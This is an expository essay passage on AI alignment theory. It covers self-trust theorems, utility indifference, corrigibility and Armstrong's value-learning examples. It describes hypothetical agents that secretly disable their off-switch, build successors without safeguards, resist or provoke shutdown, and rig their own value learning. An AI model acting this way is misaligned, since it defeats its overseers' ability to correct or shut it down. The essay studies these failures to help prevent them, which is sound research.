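The assumption about outward behaviour is a fairness condition: a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron must do no better than one that pretends to solder and then acts in the same way. This excludes the villain with the brain scanner, who cares about the agent's goals as well as its behaviour. The theorem for UDT 1.1 then takes a line or two to prove, because for every policy that includes a modification there is an equally good one that only pretends to make it. Demski finds this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust, and because no powerful agent could work out its whole policy at once.

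The second theorem does include separate decisions, but it assumes that the agent never falls into a coordination trap. According to Demski, the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, and nothing in its decision procedure supports that assumption.

The third theorem comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. Suppose the parcel program runs UDT 1.0, and in the morning it can fix the route that it will use at noon. It doesn't know which route it would otherwise choose at noon, but it knows that it will choose by UDT 1.0. Roughly, the argument runs as follows:

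1. Fixing a route now is worth as much as choosing that route at noon anyway, by fairness.
2. That is worth no more than choosing the best route at noon.
3. The best route is worth no more than whichever route the noon calculation ranks highest. "Understanding Trust" calls this assumption *faith in joint argmax*, "argmax" being the operation of picking the highest-valued option.
4. The program knows that it will follow the noon calculation, so this is what it gets by leaving itself alone.

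Step 3 assumes that the successor is reliable. In the morning, the program values the bridge at 15.5 and the ferry at 12. If it assigned a 10% chance to muddling the calculation at noon and taking the ferry, it would value leaving itself alone at 0.9 × 15.5 + 0.1 × 12 = 15.15, so it would lock in the bridge now. The theorem doesn't apply to such a program, because the program doesn't meet the assumption. Demski compares the assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and admits that the assumption almost breaks the Vingean principle.

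The assumption also sets no upper limit on how much the program can expect from its noon choice. A program that expects the choice to be worth 19, when it will really be worth 12, still satisfies the assumption. It calculates that it has no reason to interfere, even though fixing the bridge would have been better. Overconfidence can therefore help produce this kind of self-trust. An observer who wants to know whether the noon calculation is any good has to test it on actual parcels.

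The proof also covers only modifications that fix one later choice and don't trigger further modifications. It assumes an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and the known framework for doing this without contradiction requires more computation than any real machine could do. Demski hopes to build a more realistic version on logical induction, which describes how an agent with limited computing power can improve its beliefs by thinking for longer. But an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and in logical induction these can be almost anything.

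The hope is that such an agent would treat further thinking like evidence and use it when doing so helps. Demski illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased, the agent sees some practice tosses first, and the stakes are $10 and $100. If the Predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to use them, and the agent pays as long as it estimates the chance of heads at below 10/11. If the Predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and pay regardless. Nobody has yet shown how to get the same behaviour when the new information comes from thinking instead of coin tosses.

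Despite these gaps, Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach. In an online discussion of his research, he said that probabilistic results seem strong enough for the purpose and need fewer suspicious-looking devices, presumably including κ. He also thinks expected utility is a better way to describe agents. He would rather prove that the system as a whole has certain properties and keeps them, then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong, than have an agent prove that each action is safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to be useful for explaining how agents cooperate.

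Payor agreed with the reader who had suggested probabilities that a realistic agent may well need them. But he asked why anyone should trust the agent's probabilities on the safety questions that matter. The best candidate he knew of was logical induction, in which an agent comes to expect its future probabilities to agree with its present ones. He noted that even logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent's probabilities can be badly wrong for any finite time before that.

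## Consistency as a goal, a constraint or a test

A designer who can't certify an agent's reasoning still has to decide what to do about the agent's approval of its own design. She could reward the agent for that approval, or forbid any rewrite that would end it. She could use self-approval only as a test for defects during design. Or she could let the agent keep or change its design according to what it values.

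### Rewarding self-approval

Suppose she adds a bonus. The numbers here are invented purely as an illustration. The agent scores each possible successor by

value + λ × self-approval

where "value" is the expected utility of building the successor, according to the agent's present utility function. "Self-approval" is the share of alternative designs, from some fixed list, that the successor would turn down in favour of its own. The designer chooses the weight λ. One successor would do useful work and has a value of 100. It would turn down 60% of the alternatives and accept the rest, because they are faster or better informed. Another successor would sit idle. It has a value of 10 and would turn down every alternative, since any of them might do something.

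| λ | Score of the working successor | Score of the idle successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 160 | 110 |
| 225 | 235 | 235 |
| 300 | 280 | 310 |

Above λ = 225 the agent builds the idle successor. Its reasoning is correct, but the designer has told it to count contentment as an achievement. A smaller λ prevents this only for this pair of successors. If a lazier successor had a value of 99 and approved of itself completely, the agent would choose it at any λ above 2.5.

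The bonus would steer the agent away from designs that an agent using them would want to replace, such as CDT in a world full of Predictors. It would not protect the agent's goal. A stamp maximiser that rejects every design except its own gets the full bonus, so with a large enough λ, a paperclip maximiser would turn itself into one.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a similar problem with another property, willingness to accept shutdown. An agent has to cross a grid to reach a target. One tile on the way may trigger a request to shut down, and a button off the route disables such requests. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusals, the agent detours to press the button. If she rewards it for accepting requests, it goes out of its way to trigger them.

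### Forbidding rewrites

A ban doesn't reward the agent for approving of itself, so it doesn't make idleness attractive. It could stop an agent that makes slightly bad choices from gradually giving up its goals, but it would rule out the paperclip maximiser's bargain with its programmers.

A ban on inconsistent rewrites is itself code that the agent may be able to edit. Arbital's *Utility indifference* illustrates the problem with an off-switch. Suppose a program searches for ways to make paperclips, and its programmers insert a function that shuts it down when they press a button. The program's only goal is still to make paperclips. Once it predicts that the function will lead to fewer of them, it has a reason to delete the function, perhaps while hiding that the button no longer works. Before the programmers added the function, the program's code suited its goal, and it had no reason to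 change either. A designer who forbids inconsistent rewrites can therefore make an agent reflectively inconsistent if the agent's goal gives it no reason to respect the ban.

Hudson points out that a designer can't list every way of getting round a rule, because the agent may notice some that she missed. For instance, an agent forbidden to rewrite itself might build a second agent that lacks the rule.

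### Making the agent want the constraint

Arbital considers changing what the agent wants instead, so that it would write the shutdown function itself if the function were missing. The designer could give the agent one utility function for futures in which nobody presses the button and another for futures in which somebody does. But if the agent expects a utility of 100 when nobody presses the button and 20 when somebody does, it will try to stop anyone from pressing it. If the numbers are reversed, the agent will press the button itself or persuade the programmers to press it.

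Stuart Armstrong proposed paying the agent the difference. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applies this idea to an agent that pursues a utility function u until a signal tells it to pursue another function, v. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v, if the signal gets through) + E(u, if something blocks it)

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. (The signal passes through a random process with a minute chance of blocking it, so that the last term refers to something that could happen.) If the agent expects 60 from going on with u and 8 from v, then its expected utility after the change is 8 − 8 + 60 = 60, the same as without the change. Armstrong proves that it will pursue u alone before the signal and v alone afterwards, and that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the signal.

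The subtraction also removes any reason to prepare for the change. Suppose the agent dismantles equipment it would need for v, so its expectation from v falls from 8 to 1. It then gets 1 − 1 + 60, which is still 60. Armstrong accepts that indifference requires his agent to sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. The agent might also fail to maintain the code that receives the signal, or build other agents without that code. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found a similar flaw in Armstrong's earlier proposal for an off-switch, under which a self-modifying AI would not keep its shutdown function.

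Armstrong drew the general conclusion in a comment on *A probabilistic off-switch that the agent is indifferent to*, a forum post. In the design it describes, the switch has a tiny chance of being defective, and the agent doesn't mind if somebody terminates it in the worlds where the switch works. Armstrong saw that the agent might build a second agent to pursue its original goal and then terminate itself. He concluded that the design, "like most indifference designs", was reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Like the satisficer, such an agent has no objection to a successor of its own kind, and none to a successor of a more dangerous kind. The post's author suggested giving zero utility to futures in which the agent terminates itself. Armstrong thought this might help, but the agent could still build the second agent at no cost to itself. (The author has since added a note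 that the post no longer deserves attention, but Armstrong's remark covers many other designs.)

Indifference to a button can also distort decisions that have nothing to do with it. Arbital describes an agent that treats the chance of a button press as fixed at 25%, whatever it does. When an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent resolves to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then calculates as though the chance of a hit were 25%. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves a related result, that no agent can coherently and robustly satisfy both a weak condition of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition of sane betting, which restricts the agent's preferences between actions that make the event equally likely.

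Hudson takes another approach to the grid. The designer first lets the agent refuse updates without losing anything, so that it has no reason to put effort into preventing them in other ways. She then rewards each action as soon as the agent picks it. The reward equals the value the agent would have expected from that action under its original goal if it refused updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. Suppose that under the original goal the direct route is worth 10 with refusal and 5 with acceptance, and the detour is worth 8. Under the new goal, the direct route with acceptance is worth 10 plus the bonus, more than any other option. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

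This has a loophole if the agent can block updates without giving anything up. The basic version also doesn't cover agents that the agent builds, so Hudson adds an extension for them. A goal is *recursively corrigible* if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid proper updates, and if any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. In the terms used for successor agents, this is reflective stability in one chosen feature, openness to correction.

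### A test for the designer

A designer who uses self-approval only as a test doesn't change what the agent wants, so she gives it no reason to become idle or to evade a rule. She works out what an agent of this design would do if it could rewrite itself. This would expose the conflict in the paperclip program with the inserted shutdown function. If she also checked for stability, she would find the problem with Armstrong's indifferent agent. She would find nothing wrong with an ordinary paperclip maximiser, because self-approval is weak evidence about values. If she tried hundreds of designs and kept whichever passed, she would be selecting for self-approval, and might well end up with the idle agent.

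An agent can also fail the test without having a defect. Demski points out that an environment could punish tiling. If somebody destroys every agent that leaves its code alone, a well-designed agent will edit its code. A designer who sees a failure therefore has to work out whether the agent or the environment caused it.

Passing may also mean less than she hopes. Demski's theorems rule out only a *strict* preference for self-modification, so an agent that rated removing a safeguard and keeping it equally might still remove it. The theorems also treat self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects are certain. Demski reports in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* that a later paper, "Communication & Trust", gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considers this an incremental improvement.

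Demski argues that self-approval is worth studying because safeguards are of little use if an AI system has a reason to remove them and later gets the chance, either by editing its own code or by manipulating people. He would look for such a reason even if the designers thought they had ruled out self-modification.

Observing a self-modifying agent may not reveal an inconsistency. Abram Demski argues in his profile for MATS, a research mentoring programme, that a safety technique is only as good as the safety argument behind it. Such arguments are difficult to make about intelligent agents because they can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. For example, a thousand trials in which a system could not access its safeguard are poor evidence of what it would do if it could.

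Demski also doubts that a desirable property will usually persist in isolation. If the parcel program has a rule against using a flooded bridge, whether it keeps the rule depends on its beliefs about what floods do to parcels, how heavily it weighs losing them, and how it makes decisions. An argument that the rule will last must show that these will last too, so he studies whole designs.

Demski treats an agent's trust in itself as the simplest case of a wider problem: when one agent can justifiably trust another. Humans deciding whether to trust an AI system need to know whether they would have reason to wish they had built it differently. With a paperclip maximiser, they clearly would. Conversely, an AI system that trusts people, in his sense, has no wish to interfere with them, even when they have come to modify it or shut it down.

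This seems to me the best reason to care about reflective consistency, but it is only a reason to find out which properties will last. It doesn't follow that a designer should want all of them to last or reward the agent for keeping them.

### Leaving it to the agent's values

If the designer does nothing about self-approval, an agent that maximises expected utility will keep its goal in most circumstances, while remaining free to accept a profitable bargain. The agent will reject rewrites that it foresees would be harmful by its present values, but this approach doesn't detect errors in those values or the slow losses that result from choosing imperfectly. It also causes a problem if the designer hasn't finished giving the agent its values, because an agent still learning what to value has a reason to protect its current values.

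Armstrong shows this with an example called "Cake or Death". An agent is split evenly between two views, that making cakes is good and that causing deaths is good. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which view is right, and it will fully accept the answer. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because it gives each death the same weight as a cake.

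Suppose it judges everything by its present, evenly divided values. The two options are then worth:

EU(ask) = ½ × (½ × 1) + ½ × (½ × 3) = 1

EU(don't ask) = ½ × 3 = 1.5

The agent doesn't ask, because an answer of "cake" would lead it to make one cake, which its present values rate below three deaths. Scoring the future by present values, which kept the realistic chess agent from rewriting itself, here makes the agent avoid learning.

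Armstrong's first correction makes the agent judge each future by the values that are right in that future. One cake then counts as 1 if the programmer says "cake", and three deaths count as 3 if the programmer says "death". Asking is worth 2 on average and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent asks.

But suppose the agent has worked out in advance that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is now worth only 1, while not asking is worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay evenly divided until somebody tells it the answer. It therefore avoids the conversation. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would instead scheme to get somebody to say "cake".

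An agent that can predict the answer to a question about its values should already have changed them. Armstrong compares this with ordinary beliefs, where someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will convince her that it is going to rain should already expect rain. The equivalent condition for values, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics", is that no action available to the agent can change the *expected* probability that a given utility function is correct. The agent can still learn a great deal. If it considers two answers equally likely, asking an honest question can move the probability of "cake" from 50% to 0% or 100%.

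This is not quite enough. Suppose the agent will soon discover which of the two things it can make three of, and which it can make only one of. If it doesn't ask about values, it will make three of the easy thing, worth 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the *hard* thing is the right one, so it will make one of that, worth 1. The chance that cake is right is 50% either way, which satisfies the condition, yet the agent still avoids asking. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact h:

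E(P(u is correct, given h and the action)) = P(u is correct, given h)

An agent that meets this requirement already knows that if death is easy, death is wrong. Staying silent gains it nothing.

Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful. A designer might also want the agent to seek out its values actively. That would upset the balance and give the agent a reason to avoid learning some things, such as the opinion of someone likely to contradict its earlier teachers.

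In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues later distinguished two standards for a learning process. It is *unriggable* if the agent can't push the result in a preferred direction on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts about the environment, so that learning means discovering those facts. Their example is a child who will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accept the answer. Becoming a banker would earn 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor would earn 1 under the doctor reward function.

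| What the child believes beforehand | Result of choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, but on which career is a toss-up | The child discovers what they both think | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | The odds are the same, but the answer may differ | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child picks the career by picking the parent | Riggable |

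In the last case, the child asks the mother. Suppose reaching her reduces the reward by 2, from 10 to 8 by a banker's standard and from 1 to −1 by a doctor's. Reaching her is then a waste by either standard, but the child does it anyway, because 8 by the banker's standard is more than 1 by the doctor's.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as White if a coin lands heads and as Black if it lands tails. Its goal is for its own side to win, but before the toss it can arrange to have the opposite goal. It makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. This doesn't rig the process, because the probability that the agent will want White to win is one half whatever it does.

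An uninfluenceable process prevents this trick and also removes the conflict between learning and reflective consistency. The agent can permanently aim to satisfy whatever standard the facts turn out to support, and change its mind about cake as often as the evidence requires. Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designer still has to decide which facts should count.

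### Good features and mistakes

An agent can also fail to learn from corrections that it isn't trying to avoid. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on work by Wang and colleagues on agents that edit how they learn. An edit may improve performance now while enlarging the range of rules the agent can represent. If that range grows without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise. The agent could then behave properly in the cases its programmers corrected but keep making the same mistake elsewhere.

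This affects when a designer should make an agent's values permanent. Let p be the chance that they are right at present. If she leaves them open to change, let d be the chance that right values go wrong and c the chance that somebody corrects wrong ones. Then

P(right in the end, if fixed now) = p

P(right in the end, if left open) = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

and leaving them open is better when p is below c / (c + d). To take some invented figures, if d is 10% and c is 50%, she should fix the values only if she is more than about 83% sure of them. At 60%, leaving them open raises the chance of ending up with the right ones to 74%. But if the agent's edits have made correction so ineffective that c is only 5%, the threshold falls to about 33%, and leaving the values open lowers the chance from 60% to 56%.

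Early in an agent's development, p is likely to be low. Hudson lists several reasons a designer may later need to change the agent's goal. The designer may have specified it badly, as when training a model to please users makes it sycophantic. The agent may have learned something other than what she specified, or she may come to want something different. Locking in the goal early would preserve these mistakes along with whatever she got right.

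A designer can treat different features differently, however. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that the techniques an agent would need to defer to people about decision theory and prior probabilities already seem necessary for deferring to them about values. If he is right, a designer could concentrate on making deference stable and leave much of the rest open. Deference can also preserve mistakes if the agent defers to the wrong people. Hudson's definition therefore covers only updates that arrive through designated channels, and Armstrong similarly wants an agent to resist illegitimate attempts to change its values. Somebody has to choose those channels before the agent starts learning, and the agent will protect them even if they were chosen badly.
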